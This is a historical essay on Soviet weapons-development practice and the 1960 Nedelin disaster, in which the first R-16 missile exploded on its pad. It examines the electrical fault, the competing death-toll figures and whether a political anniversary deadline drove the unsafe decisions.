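# Soviet and Russian rushed weapons programmes, from the 1960 Nedelin disaster to the Uran-9 combat robot

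## How did the Soviet Union develop and test weapons?

For half a century the Soviet Union developed its weapons through a centralised system of state design bureaus, industrial ministries and military inspectors, directed by the Communist Party leadership. The system produced tanks, aircraft and missiles in very large numbers, and parts of it survive in Russia under other names. It also produced rushed programmes, in which the people in charge skip, merge or reorder tests or safety steps to meet a deadline set for non-engineering reasons. The best-known candidate is the R-16, a missile that exploded on its launch pad in October 1960 while crews were repairing it. It is less clear whether the same label fits the Uran-9, a Russian combat robot that performed badly in Syria nearly sixty years later.

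Barry found in *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* (1996) that the formal procedure for developing a weapon changed little after 1939. Soviet leaders also interfered informally throughout this period.

### Who did what

A design bureau was a state organisation of engineers who worked on one family of weapons under a chief designer. *The Soviet Weapons Industry* (1986), a report by the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, counted roughly 50 major bureaus, with 150 to 200 weapons in development at any one time, and about 150 large plants that assembled the weapons. The chief designer mattered more than a Western project manager. Stalin wanted one identifiable person to answer for each weapon, and several designers of his time went to prison when their weapons failed. In later decades, the government decrees that authorised a weapon still made its designer legally accountable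 for delivering it.

Bureaus also competed with one another for work. According to Siddiqi's *Fighting Each Other* (2014), a history of the Soviet moon rocket, a bureau without a large contract could wither, so chief designers exaggerated what their weapons would do and promised very optimistic timetables. Impossible deadlines could therefore come from the designers themselves.

The industrial ministries were above the bureaus, and from December 1957 the Military-Industrial Commission was above the ministries, coordinating all weapons work across the government. Its founding instructions required it to oversee the creation and "quick introduction into production" of missiles and other arms. Many of its leaders were veterans of the missile industry and on good terms with the missile designers. According to Siddiqi, the commission often approved several proposals for the same requirement for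 fear of offending the designers' patrons. Russia set up a new commission with the same name in March 2006. It answers directly to the president, according to Agentura.ru's *Military-Industrial Commission under the Russian Government*.

The defence ministry stationed military representatives, mostly engineers, in the factories. They checked materials and production methods, ran trials on finished weapons and could refuse to accept them, a real power that civilian customers lacked. *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000), a study of Soviet archives named after the Russian word for military acceptance, puts their number at 20,281 in 1940, perhaps 30 to 50 in a typical plant. Factories found ways to influence these inspectors. In the early 1930s managers paid them bonuses that rose with the quantity they passed. The government banned the bonuses in 1934, and by 1938 the defence commissar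 was forbidding the inspectors to accept apartments, furniture and cars.

Most of that evidence comes from the 1930s. Émigrés interviewed after the war did describe representatives who covered up defective tank turrets and submarine structures, but in each case the authorities found out and imprisoned the men, so nobody can say how common the practice was. The representatives' conflicting duties may have mattered more. According to the Directorate of Intelligence, they had to enforce both the technical specification and the delivery deadline, and had to choose between them when they could not meet both.

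Finished prototypes went to a test range, a military proving ground with its own staff and instruments. The first missile range, Kapustin Yar, dates from 1946. For each important weapon, the government also formed a state commission, a temporary body of officers, officials and designers that ran the official trials and recommended whether to accept the weapon. A senior officer chaired the commission and reported directly to the country's leaders. Vasily Voznyuk, who commanded Kapustin Yar for 27 years, chaired many of these commissions.

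Having an officer chair the commission gave the armed forces some protection against designers who oversold their weapons, but much less against the Soviet leadership. The party controlled appointments, and Barry points out that Stalin could choose a commission's members to guarantee the verdict he wanted. This is an inference from how appointments worked, and Barry gives no example of a rigged trial.

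### From decree to combat duty

A project could begin with a request from the military, a designer's own proposal, or a request and a proposal quietly arranged to match. It could also begin with an order from the top, as when Stalin demanded a copy of the American B-29 bomber and the leadership assigned it to the Tupolev bureau without a competition. A major weapon needed a joint decree of the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. The military and the design bureau then wrote a detailed specification, which governed the rest of the project.

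A single decree approved a Soviet weapons programme and committed the resources for it, whereas the US Congress reviews a weapon's budget every year. This gave Soviet designers more stability than their American counterparts, but it left the leadership without easy chances to stop a programme. The Directorate of Intelligence gives the example of the MiG-25 interceptor, which was designed to catch the B-70, a high-flying American bomber. Soviet factories built hundreds of MiG-25s even though the United States had cancelled the B-70 in the early 1960s.

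The first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) illustrates the later stages. An ICBM is a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead more than 5,500 km. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, then the warhead coasts through space and falls on its target about half an hour after launch. A bomber takes hours to cover the same distance and has to get past fighters. Pravda's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), published in the party newspaper that August, described a scientific success, but American readers could see that distance no longer protected them. A government could benefit politically from a missile as soon as it could announce it, possibly well before a crew could fire it in war.

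In February 1953 the USSR Council of Ministers, in *On the Plan of Scientific-Research Work on Long-Range Missiles in 1953-1955*, ordered research towards a guided two-stage missile with a range of at least 8,000 km. Two years later another decree created a launch range for it near Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, the future Baikonur Cosmodrome. The missile, by then called the R-7, first flew on 15 May 1957. It flew well for 70 seconds, then left its planned path, as Siddiqi notes in *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*, a guide to the archive papers. Pravda announced the missile on 27 August, and it entered service around 1960.

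That first flight was not scandalous. Missile engineers start on the ground, where they fire engines on a stand, shake and heat the structure and check the wiring. They then run flight tests, first to find faults and later to show the state commission that the missile meets its specification. Until the end of the 1960s, though, Soviet engineers relied more on flights and less on ground tests than they did later. As a result, a fault that a test stand might have exposed could first appear in a fuelled missile on the launch pad.

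Acceptance into service is the formal decision that a weapon has passed its trials and belongs to the armed forces. For a major weapon, this required a second joint decree, which also authorised full production. Combat duty is a separate status, in which a crew mans a missile or warning system and keeps it ready for real use. Under a provisional form, "experimental combat duty", a unit can operate a system before everyone has agreed that it works. An official who calls a missile "ready" may mean that it has reached any of these stages, or only that it has had a good test flight.

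### Where the dates came from

Decrees often set deadlines. A February 1953 decree required the Ministry of the Defence Industry to finish ten R-5 missiles, a shorter-range type, and submit them for trials that October. Malyshev, Vannikov and colleagues (1953), the officials in charge of nuclear and missile work, quoted it in a letter to the party leadership. Later decrees could speed up a programme already under way. Barry's list of known decrees includes one from August 1958 to accelerate the R-16 and another from May 1959 that took the bureau developing it off naval missiles for the same purpose.

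Other deadlines came from the political calendar. The Soviet Union marked the anniversary of the 1917 revolution every 7 November with a parade through Red Square, and ministries and factories were expected to have successes to report at the party congress every few years. In 1946 the leadership wanted the first post-war jet fighters to fly over Red Square for the anniversary, with at least ten of each of two competing types. It gave the design bureaus two and a half months and assigned a deputy minister to each to clear obstacles. The bureaus met the deadline, but fog kept the aircraft on the ground that day. This account comes from the memoirs of Alexander Yakovlev, one of the designers. It shows that the leadership set the deadline for the sake of the parade, but not that anyone dropped a test to meet it.

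Designers and their subcontractors earned bonuses for completing a programme and risked penalties for falling short. Officials also used intimidation to enforce deadlines. In the early 1950s Lavrenty Beria, who ran the security police, reportedly telephoned the armaments minister every day about missiles. He once threatened a senior official over slow engine production and assigned him two "bodyguards" to report on him. Factory managers resorted to "storming", making as much as half of a month's output in the last ten days, which often lowered quality.

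The Directorate of Intelligence believed that Soviet weapons designers avoided risk because they had to keep to a schedule. They chose parts that they knew a factory could make in time and left improvements for the next model. The engine of the T-34 tank derived from an aircraft engine of the 1920s, and versions of it were still powering tanks some 40 years later. A designer with a fixed deadline could avoid cutting tests by choosing a less ambitious design. This was much harder for weapons with few proven parts to borrow, such as the first ICBMs.

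### What a test is for

Test and evaluation is the trials and analysis a military uses to find out whether a weapon works, how often it fails and under what conditions. Measuring how often it fails takes the longest. If a missile fails on one flight in four, and each flight is independent of the others, its chance of getting through three test flights without a failure is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Over ten flights, the chance drops to about 6%. A commission that cuts testing from ten flights to three to save a few months therefore makes it about seven times as likely that this unreliable missile will show no failures.

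Who does the testing also matters. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition*, a 1986 comparison by the auditing agency of the US Congress, found two main types of test in France, Britain, West Germany and Israel. Developmental tests help engineers find and correct faults, while operational tests have ordinary troops use the weapon in roughly field conditions. GAO noted that each American service gives operational testing to an agency separate from the developer. A Soviet state commission fell somewhere between developer-run and independent testing. An officer chaired it, and the weapon's makers were among its members.

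The consequences of a mistake during missile testing depended a great deal on the propellants. The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils at about −183°C. Early versions took as much as 20 hours to prepare for launch, which Siddiqi calls practically useless for a surprise attack. The military wanted liquids that could be stored in a missile's tanks at ordinary temperatures, so that it could wait, fuelled, for an order. Many such combinations are hypergolic, meaning that the fuel and the oxidiser ignite on contact, so the missile doesn't need a complicated ignition system. But a leak can start a fire if the two liquids meet, and many of them are highly toxic, which makes work on a fuelled missile dangerous.

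Robots pose a different testing problem because remote control and autonomy need different tests. Under remote control, a person operates the vehicle from a distance over a radio link and makes the decisions. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as finding or attacking a target, without a person directing each step. A vehicle can combine the two, as when an operator steers it and chooses its targets while software keeps the gun steady. For remote control, testers need to know how far the link reaches, how buildings and jamming affect it, and how well the operator can see through the cameras. For autonomy, they need to know what the machine will do in situations nobody planned for, which takes far more trials. In an AI-enabled weapon, software trained on data does part of the navigation, target recognition or decision-making. The Uran-9 was remotely controlled in Syria,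 so a lost radio link there is little evidence of how well a machine recognises a tank.

### Four questions for each case

An accident in a rushed programme may have been unrelated to the rush. Four questions help to determine whether haste contributed, and they apply to both a 1960 missile and a 2018 robot.

1. **Who set the date?** It may have been a party leader with an anniversary in mind, or a designer who promised too much to win the contract. If the date followed from the engineering itself, the programme was not a rushed one.
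2. **Which test or safety step did the programme drop?** An answer requires some idea of the original plan. Long hours and a bad outcome are not enough.
3. **Who could have stopped the work?** On paper a military representative could reject a part and a state commission could refuse its recommendation. It matters whether anyone tried, and what happened to them.
4. **Who learned from the result?** The bureau that built the weapon might correct a fault that other bureaus, or the soldiers who used the weapon, never heard about.

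The last question is often the hardest to answer for the Soviet period. Censors kept failures out of print until about 1988, and participants who have spoken since then contradict one another, as Siddiqi warns in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history of the Soviet space programme.

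## What happened to the R-16 missile on 24 October 1960?

At 18:45 local time on 24 October 1960, the second-stage engine of the first R-16 ignited while the missile was on its launch pad at Tyuratam. The flame burned into the full first stage below and set fire to more than 100 tonnes of propellant. About 200 to 250 people were nearby, and at least 74 of them died, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Historians usually call the accident the Nedelin disaster.

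The surviving evidence consists of a small set of official documents and a larger body of memoirs by people who were on or near the pad, or who knew someone who was. The documents include the investigating commission's final report and several papers that, according to Siddiqi, were published in 1994: Yangel's first message to Moscow, a preliminary accident report from the next day, and lists of the dead and injured. The documents establish the electrical fault, but almost all the evidence of what people said to one another that day is in the memoirs. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* combines both kinds of evidence in a day-by-day chronology.

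### A missile with known faults

The R-16 was a two-stage missile from OKB-586, Mikhail Yangel's design bureau. It stood about 30 metres high and weighed 141 tonnes fully fuelled. Its fuel was UDMH and its oxidiser was nitric acid mixed with nitrogen tetroxide. Both were toxic, and they ignited on contact with each other.

In September 1960 Yangel authorised delivery of the first flight missile, number LD1-3T, although many technical problems remained unsolved. Testing at the range began on 26 September, and veterans later agreed that the missile gave trouble from the first day. Soldiers and civilian specialists ran tests until late each evening. Factory workers then made alterations overnight, according to a history of the accident by the Baikonur veteran O. S. Boltenko on the website of KPI, the Kyiv polytechnic. Boltenko first came to the range in 1964, so his account is second-hand.

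Much of the trouble was in the control system, a new design from OKB-692, Boris Konoplev's bureau in Kharkiv. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a rocketry forum post by the pseudonymous Lorenzo von Matterhorn, retells the account in Boris Chertok's memoir. In this version, feuds among the designers kept Yangel from hiring Nikolai Pilyugin, who had designed most of the major guidance systems of the time. Konoplev was inventive but unsystematic, and the equipment arrived with little testing and ambiguous instructions. Yangel also decided against building a practice missile, so the men who fuelled LD1-3T had never done it before. Chertok is a valuable witness but not an impartial one, because he had been a deputy to Sergei Korolev, Yangel's main rival.

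The state commission, chaired by Nedelin, met on 3 October and set the launch for 23 October. On 20 October, after more trouble with the control system, the engineers declared the tests in the assembly building complete. Missile LD1-3T left the building at eight the next morning and was upright on the left-hand pad of Site 41 an hour later.

### The failures of 23 October

The first checks on the pad went well, and on 23 October the crew filled the tanks. Everyone without a job to do was supposed to leave before fuelling began. About 150 people stayed, and according to several accounts Nedelin and Yangel were among them.

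During the fuelling or soon afterwards, the crew found a leak of about 142 to 145 drops a minute, which is less than half a litre an hour at the usual 20 drops to the millilitre. The technical managers judged it acceptable as long as it stayed contained, and assigned soldiers from a chemical unit to watch it. The leak gave people a reason to stand beside the missile, though it did not start the fire the next day.

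The launch team next had to open the membranes, discs that closed the pipes between the tanks and the engines. A small explosive charge burst each disc on command. A disc could burst only once, so nobody could test it beforehand. The missile had no reliable instrument to show that a disc had opened, so Yangel sent men into the tail compartment to listen for the bursts. They went without gas masks, which would have made it harder to hear.

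At about six in the evening, the control panel sent the command to burst the second-stage oxidiser membranes. Because of faults in the panel's design and manufacture, the first-stage fuel-line membranes burst instead. The men in the dark compartment heard a noise from the wrong part of the missile, then saw a flash near a first-stage engine and smelled burnt powder. The flash came from a second failure, in which explosive charges on the valves of one of the three first-stage engines fired by themselves. Then the A-120 current distributor, which supplied the missile's electrical power, failed too.

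These failures were probably connected. According to Boltenko, engineers found a bundle of wires with its insulation completely melted late that evening, and concluded that a short circuit had set off the valve charges. The spent membrane charges had apparently closed a circuit through the distributor. If Boltenko is right, one misdirected command led to all the damage the crew had to repair over the next 24 hours.

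### Why nobody drained the tanks

The membranes kept the propellants out of the pumps and valves, because the liquids slowly damaged the seals there. According to *Unleashing hell*, a history of the missile in The Space Review, even the R-16s that later entered service could stay fuelled for only a few days at a time. With membranes already burst, LD1-3T had less time. RussianSpaceWeb gives a limit of two days, while Boltenko puts it at about 24 hours. The managers moved the launch to 19:00 on 24 October, roughly 25 hours after the membranes burst, which left about a day to spare under RussianSpaceWeb's limit and no time under Boltenko's.

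The other option was to drain the missile, but no procedure for this existed. None of the accounts explains why. LD1-3T was the first R-16 to reach a launch pad, and its designers may have seen little point in planning to drain a missile that could not fly afterwards. Its engines would have had to go back to the factory, where workers would take them apart and replace every seal. Boltenko estimates that preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month, too long for Nedelin and Yangel, who hoped to mark the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November with a successful launch.

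Some officers proposed draining the missile anyway. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the range, later claimed that his team had asked to empty the tanks and take it off the pad. According to Chertok, only Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, a department chief at the range, argued for this in front of the commission. Nedelin reportedly replied that they would modify the missile on the pad because "the nation is waiting for us". Others remembered him shouting that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things. This would have been a reasonable point if the missile had been in service rather than awaiting its first test flight.

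All these remarks come from memoirs, and Gerchik had an obvious interest in remembering an objection. But the accounts agree that somebody proposed draining the missile and that the leadership refused. Titov is on the official list of people injured the next day.

The managers' refusal meant that the crew had to repair a fully fuelled missile. The first Soviet article on the accident, in the magazine *Ogonyok* in April 1989, called this one of the gravest possible violations of safety rules. According to a summary in the Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*, the article said workers had removed hatches and welded on the missile while its tanks were full.

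It is unclear how tired the crew were. Chertok writes that they worked for 72 hours without a break, and Siddiqi also describes repairs continuing through the night. But RussianSpaceWeb reports that the managers stopped for the night on 23 October, and Boltenko writes that the most dangerous job, replacing the distributor, was done the next day.

### The last hour

The state commission met for the last time on the afternoon of 24 October. Engineers reported that the Kharkiv panel had sent its command to the wrong membranes. According to Boltenko, the commission decided that operators should reset another device, the programming current distributor, half an hour before launch to prevent more stray commands.

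This device, known by its Russian initials PTR, controlled the order in which the missile's equipment switched on. Like the timer dial on an old washing machine, it was moved forward one step at a time by a motor, and at each step it sent current to a different part of the missile. It was supposed to start at zero and run forward during the flight. Earlier tests had left it in its post-launch position, so somebody had to turn it back to zero past the same contacts, which was harmless as long as the circuits had no power.

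By 18:45 they did have power, and the crew had removed the other safeguards as well:

1. **The second-stage membranes were open.** The crew no longer trusted the control panel, so engineers carried a battery up the service ladder and fired each charge by hand, about an hour before the explosion. Only one valve now kept the propellants out of the second-stage engine.
2. **The onboard batteries were live.** One source told RussianSpaceWeb that the crew had activated them early because they worried about the cold. Boltenko describes this as a normal step an hour before launch.
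3. **The interlocks were off.** Earlier operations had released the locks that prevented the second-stage engine from starting.
4. **An operator turned the PTR back to zero.** On the way, it sent current to a pneumatic valve called VO-8. This was a backup command, meant to make sure that the second stage ignited in flight. The valve opened, the fuel and oxidiser met, and the engine started.

The second stage sat on top of the first, so its exhaust struck the first stage's oxidiser tank. Once the flame had broken through that tank and the fuel tank, the propellants mixed and ignited on contact.

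The fire would not have happened if the operators had returned the PTR to zero before the crew activated the batteries. The contact for VO-8 would then have had no power, and the PTR would have turned without effect. The investigating commission came to the same conclusion. Doing the reset about half an hour earlier would have added almost no time.

Siddiqi notes that the control system lacked a circuit to block stray commands to the second stage. Such a circuit might have protected the crew even though the two steps were done in the wrong order.

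Nobody noticed the danger because, according to Boltenko, the commission members did not consider that the batteries would already be live when the reset took place. They may also have lacked the means to check. According to one memoir, the only diagram of the missile's electrical system available that day was a rough draft, and the engineer carrying it could not get permission to enter the launch pad, where some 250 other people were already present.

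Accounts differ on whether the operator meant to turn the PTR. Yoon (2004), in *Nedelin Disaster*, blames a technician who reset it by accident. Sergei Khrushchev, the son of the Soviet leader, wrote in a memoir that a witness in the command bunker heard one man ask, "So should I move PTR to zero?" and another answer, "Go ahead." This secondhand report is weak evidence, but it fits Boltenko's account of a planned reset better than it fits an accident. If the reset was planned, the operator was following instructions and the mistake was in the plan.

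Explanations published before the documents came out gave other causes. *Ogonyok* blamed an electrical distributor that workers were still installing, which had "somehow" sent the command. The magazine may have confused the A-120, which the crew had to replace, with the PTR. Oberg (1990), in *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, thought that a technician had probably plugged the first stage's cable into a socket on the second. The commission's report supports neither version.

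### Who was on the pad

The state commission was supposed to watch the launch from a ground control station 800 metres away, where workers had built a wooden terrace. When the managers announced another delay of 30 minutes, Nedelin demanded a ride to the pad to find out what was happening, and many subordinates followed. Gerchik sent for a chair for Nedelin and a couch for the other officials. Nedelin sat 15 to 20 metres from the missile.

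Witnesses say Nedelin had received at least two calls from the Kremlin that day, possibly from Khrushchev himself, asking when the R-16 would fly. Close associates later described his decision to go to the pad as dedication to the programme. Other veterans thought his presence only distracted the crew and made the pad less safe.

RussianSpaceWeb and Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) both put the crowd at about 250, while Siddiqi puts it at about 200. The forum version of Chertok's memoir divides the 250 into 100 people working on the missile and 150 spectators. Lieutenant Colonel Yevgeny Ostashev, for example, led the testing of Korolev's R-7 and had nothing to do with the R-16. He had come to get Nedelin's signature on paperwork for a new R-7 launch site, and died on the pad.

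Gerchik, as head of the range, and Lieutenant Colonel R. M. Grigoryants, who was in charge of testing the R-16, both had the formal authority to clear the area. Neither felt able to enforce the rules against Nedelin, their superior officer. Grigoryants may have been adding to the pressure. Just after firing the second-stage membranes by hand, Khachaturyan, one of Yangel's lead designers, went down to the bunker and found its commander, Aleksandr Matrenin, unusually agitated. Matrenin complained that Grigoryants was constantly rushing the crew.

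The leaders of the state commission had the authority to order an evacuation, but they were breaking the rule themselves. Nedelin chaired the commission, and his three deputies were Yangel, Gerchik and Lev Grishin, a senior defence industry official. All four were at or near the missile that evening.

At least two memoirs describe someone asking Nedelin to move. In one, quoted by Siddiqi, Nedelin replied, "What's there to be afraid of? Am I not an officer?" In Chertok's version, General A. I. Sokolov, another commission member, suggested moving further away and Nedelin called him a coward. Sokolov took offence and left for Moscow, which probably saved his life.

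Yangel had been just as careless about the safety rules, but survived because he went for a cigarette a few minutes before the explosion. The accounts agree on the cigarette but differ on most other details. In most of them, General Aleksandr Mrykin invited him. According to Siddiqi, Mrykin was thinking of giving up smoking and wanted one last cigarette. Chertok wrote that two engineers, Iosifyan and Bogomolov, went along hoping to persuade Yangel to postpone the launch again. Oberg, drawing on *Ogonyok*, writes that Yangel stepped into a fireproof hut because he was nervous. RussianSpaceWeb places the group outside the boundary of the launch complex. After the explosion Yangel tried to run back to the pad, and colleagues had to hold him back. Boltenko writes that Yangel burned both hands trying to rescue people.

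Grishin had reportedly meant to join Yangel for the cigarette but was still on the pad when the engine started. He reached safety with severe burns and both legs broken, but died in hospital 11 days later. Gerchik was right beside the missile, checking the leak, and survived with serious burns. He attributed his survival to a gust of wind that blew the flames the other way.

Others had less chance of escape. A fence surrounded the pad, and fresh tar melted under people's feet. Some jumped into pits around the launch complex and suffocated in the fumes. The explosions lasted about 20 seconds and the fire about two hours. Colleagues could identify Nedelin only by a medal. Konoplev, who had been supervising the control system checks from a bus parked on the pad, could be identified only by his height.

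### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 60 to about 300. Most of the differences come from how long after the explosion each count continued, and whether it was based on lists of names or on memory.

| Deaths | What the figure includes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | People killed on the pad: 57 military and 17 civilian | Official list of 28 October 1960 |
| 78 | The 74, plus four who died in hospital | Later official Russian count |
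| 90 | The 74, plus 16 who died of their injuries | RussianSpaceWeb |
| 92 | The 90, plus two soldiers whose bodies searchers found outside the site | RussianSpaceWeb |
| 122 | The 74, plus 48 who died over the following weeks | Yoon |
| 126 | All deaths, without a breakdown | Chertok's memoir |
| 165 | The highest figure among the reports that Siddiqi compared | Siddiqi |
| About 300 | A spy's report | Oleg Penkovsky |

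The number 74 causes some confusion because it is both the number of people on the first list of dead and the number of military personnel among the final 92 dead. The other 18 were civilians. The list of 28 October recorded another 49 people as injured, including Grishin, whose later death brought the number of civilian dead to 18.

Official Russian figures also vary. The Russian Emergencies Ministry's 2021 memorial notice, *День, когда не стартуют ракеты* ("The day when rockets do not launch"), gives 74 deaths in the fire and adds that some of the 49 injured died in hospital. The ministry's 2024 notice, *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре*, gives an official total of 78 and mentions Chertok's figure of 126. The totals of 78 and 90 start from the same list and differ only in the number of hospital deaths, with four in the first and sixteen in the second.

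The cemetery at Leninsk, the town that served the range, provides a rough check on the death toll. When Oberg visited in 1990, the memorial had 54 names, not including Nedelin's. A guide guessed that the families of about 40 other victims had received the bodies for burial at home, which would make the total about 94, close to RussianSpaceWeb's 92. Boltenko also gives 54 as the number of soldiers in the mass grave. RussianSpaceWeb puts 84 soldiers and officers there, which is impossible if only 74 military personnel died.

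The figures above 100 are harder to support. If 48 people died later, as Yoon says, then nearly all of the 49 people on the injured list died, unless the list left many out. Adding the 49 injured to the 74 dead gives 123, close to both 122 and 126, so an early writer may have counted everyone on the two lists as dead, though this is only a guess. Siddiqi, who accepts 126, describes the 74 as the people the authorities had identified by 28 October. The fire left many bodies unrecognisable, so the first list could have missed some of the dead.

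The evidence for the lowest and highest death tolls is poor. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150, but the official list has more than 60 names. The forum post's statement that all but a handful of the 250 people on the pad died also conflicts with that list. The figure of about 300 comes from a 1965 newspaper report, held in the CIA's files, about Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. Penkovsky also believed that the missile was nuclear-powered. The best-supported total is 92, although the true number may be somewhat higher.

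## Was the political deadline to blame for the R-16 disaster?

The usual explanation for the disaster is that Marshal Nedelin wanted the R-16 to fly before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November 1960. The deadline probably explains why he refused to drain the damaged missile. It is a much weaker explanation for the electrical fault that started the engine, or for the crowd already on the pad during fuelling on 23 October, before the first serious failure.

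### The evidence for a deadline

The main account comes from Chertok, Korolev's former deputy. As Smithsonian magazine summarises it, the first R-16 launch was due in July 1961, and work was already ahead of schedule when Nedelin decided to launch by 7 November 1960, about eight months earlier than originally planned.

The July 1961 date may have been obsolete by then. The government had been ordering the bureau to speed up the R-16 since 1958. Gerchik, the head of the range, recalled that the Council of Ministers approved the missile's state commission in February 1960, about 17 months before that date, though Matrenin, the bunker commander, put the approval in September 1960. If Gerchik was right, the government was already preparing for flight trials early in 1960, and the anniversary may have been only the last of several reasons to bring the launch forward.

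Some evidence that the anniversary drove the rush is much older than the memoirs. An intelligence report from March 1963 (CIA, 1963) describes a special effort to finish a new missile engine as a "gift" for the 43rd anniversary of the revolution. The informant knew that the second stage had ignited early and burned through the first, but he also thought that the engine used nuclear propulsion and that Nedelin had just come out of a concrete shelter after a failed launch command. The Washington Post's *SOVIET SECRET WEAPON KILLED 300 IN '60 BLAST* (1965) also linked the rush to the anniversary, using material from the spy Oleg Penkovsky. Penkovsky made the same mistake about nuclear propulsion, so both reports probably go back to him and should count as one piece of evidence. Even so, the story was circulating by early 1963, so Chertok can't have invented it later to embarrass a rival bureau.

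It is less clear who wanted the date. The CIA's informant claimed that Khrushchev had ordered intensive work on the engine, which is not the same as setting the launch date. RussianSpaceWeb describes the flight as a present that Nedelin and Yangel both hoped to give him. Lorenzo von Matterhorn writes that Nedelin pressured Yangel, but that some people consider Yangel a willing participant. According to Boltenko's history for the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, Nedelin reported to Khrushchev in person every day on the preparations. These reports and the calls from the Kremlin on 24 October suggest that Khrushchev was following the launch closely. If Nedelin had agreed to a month's delay, he would have had to tell Khrushchev almost immediately.

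In early 1961, a few months after the R-16 disaster, Korolev proposed launching the first cosmonaut in late April, in time for May Day. According to Siddiqi, Khrushchev flatly refused to link the flight to a holiday and told Korolev to move it earlier or later. Siddiqi assumes that Khrushchev was worried about a catastrophic failure. Khrushchev may have learned this caution from the R-16, or he may never have asked for the R-16 to be launched in time for an anniversary.

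### The races with the Americans and with Korolev

Other accounts describe haste but don't mention the anniversary. According to the Los Angeles Times, *Ogonyok*'s 1989 article blamed the race to catch up with the Americans. *Mishaps of the Space Age*, a web page from the American television series NOVA, refers to pressure to prove that the Soviet Union had working ICBMs. That pressure certainly existed. Siddiqi calls the R-7 a relative failure as a weapon. Days before the planned R-16 launch, Khrushchev told the United Nations that his country was producing strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine", which was untrue of ICBMs. The R-16 was the missile most likely to make his claim true, and it would have been just as urgent without the anniversary.

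Yangel's team was also competing openly with Korolev's to build the missile that would replace the R-7. Korolev stayed with liquid oxygen for his R-9, while Yangel used propellants that could stay in the tanks. According to the forum post, Yangel's side hoped to outdo Korolev by flying early.

The two men also had different priorities. Irina Bystrova (2023), a historian reviewing a three-volume collection of documents on the Soviet missile forces, notes that Korolev regarded space as his life's work. Yangel was the leading example of the designers who concentrated on weapons. The armed forces had good reason to prefer Yangel's approach. In January 1961 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, asked the party leadership to relieve his ministry of building launch sites and ground stations for spacecraft with no combat use. He put the cost at 200 million roubles over three years.

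A lot of money was at stake for a designer who could satisfy the military. Missiles made up 8.5% of the defence ministry's orders in 1958, 31.9% in 1960 and 43.8% in 1961. This gave Yangel a motive to hurry, but none of these accounts identifies a test he dropped because of the R-9. Chertok, who worked for a rival designer, is also a poor judge of Yangel's motives.

### Faults that did not depend on the date

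An R-16 with the same wiring would have been just as dangerous in July 1961, because the control system could still have started the second-stage engine. The anniversary also had nothing to do with Yangel's choice of Konoplev to design the system.

More time would have helped only if the engineers had used it for the right test. According to the investigating commission, the fault had not shown up "during all previous tests". To find it, the engineers needed to turn the PTR back to zero with the power on and the tanks empty, and watch the VO-8 valve. A practice missile would have let the crew rehearse the whole countdown, possibly including this step, but Yangel had decided against building one. He may have wanted to save time, or may have followed the Soviet habit of finding faults in flight.

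The lack of a draining procedure is equally hard to attribute to the deadline. Any missile with corrosive propellants needs a plan for a cancelled launch, and eight more months would have given Yangel's engineers time to write one. But they apparently saw no need for one when they fuelled the missile, and nobody knows whether they would have thought of it later.

The pad was crowded because Gerchik and Grigoryants could not bring themselves to enforce the rules against Nedelin, who was a deputy defence minister as well as their commander. The state commission was also unlikely to restrain him. Eight of its 18 members were chief designers or deputy chief designers, and the rest were officers and officials. One member, Konoplev, had to help decide what to do about his own faulty equipment. The commission's chairman was an officer, who was supposed to protect the armed forces from designers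 who promised too much, but Nedelin, who held the post, was in at least as much of a hurry as the missile's designer.

### What Brezhnev's commission found

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the formal head of state, to investigate with a group of experts. They reached the burned-out pad by nine the next morning. Sergei Khrushchev wrote that his father had warned them not to rush to judgement.

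In its final report, the commission named "shortcomings in the design of the control system" as the direct cause of the accident, because they allowed the valve to open during launch preparations. It also criticised the test managers for being too confident that the missile was safe and for making decisions without thorough analysis. The conclusions that RussianSpaceWeb quotes do not mention the anniversary.

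Several of the investigators were hardly neutral, though they may have thought that the date was unimportant. Dmitry Ustinov headed the Military-Industrial Commission. Konstantin Rudnev headed the state committee for defence technology, and one of his deputies there, Lev Grishin, was dying of his burns. According to Siddiqi, two other members, Tabakov and Tyulin, came from institutes that had contributed heavily to the R-16. Siddiqi also writes that Yangel himself led a special commission formed immediately after the explosion, which was probably an earlier technical inquiry. An inquiry into the schedule would have implicated the leadership and some of the investigators, so it was much safer to blame the control system, whose chief designer was dead.

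Boltenko's and Siddiqi's accounts both support the technical finding. But the commission's silence about the deadline is only weak evidence that the deadline didn't matter.

The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. It also wanted workers to repair the pad within 10 to 15 days and finish a second one, so that flights could resume in November 1960. The anniversary would almost certainly have passed by then, so the investigators were in a hurry for some other reason, most likely the race with the United States.

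Brezhnev told the staff at Tyuratam that the commission did not intend to punish anybody. "All guilty had been punished already," he reportedly said. Under Stalin, designers had gone to prison for lesser failures. Without the prospect of a trial, witnesses could speak more freely about the wiring, but nobody had to establish who had rejected the proposal to drain the missile, or why.

### The case for a cultural cause

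In *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (*Journal of Space Safety Engineering*, 2015), Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues looked for a deeper cause than the deadline or the wiring. They proposed that the main contributing factor was a systemic flaw in safety management, produced by cultural and political values. They examined this using a chronology of the events leading up to the accident, interviews and existing literature, and concluded that cultural and political influences were primary causes. They also argued that these influences created a style of safety management that continued to endanger aerospace work in the Soviet Union and other countries.

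Their explanation accounts best for the crowd at the launch pad, because the officers in charge of the range and the tests would not order a marshal to leave. It accounts less well for the flaw in the control system, because engineers in any country can forget to include a circuit that blocks stray commands.

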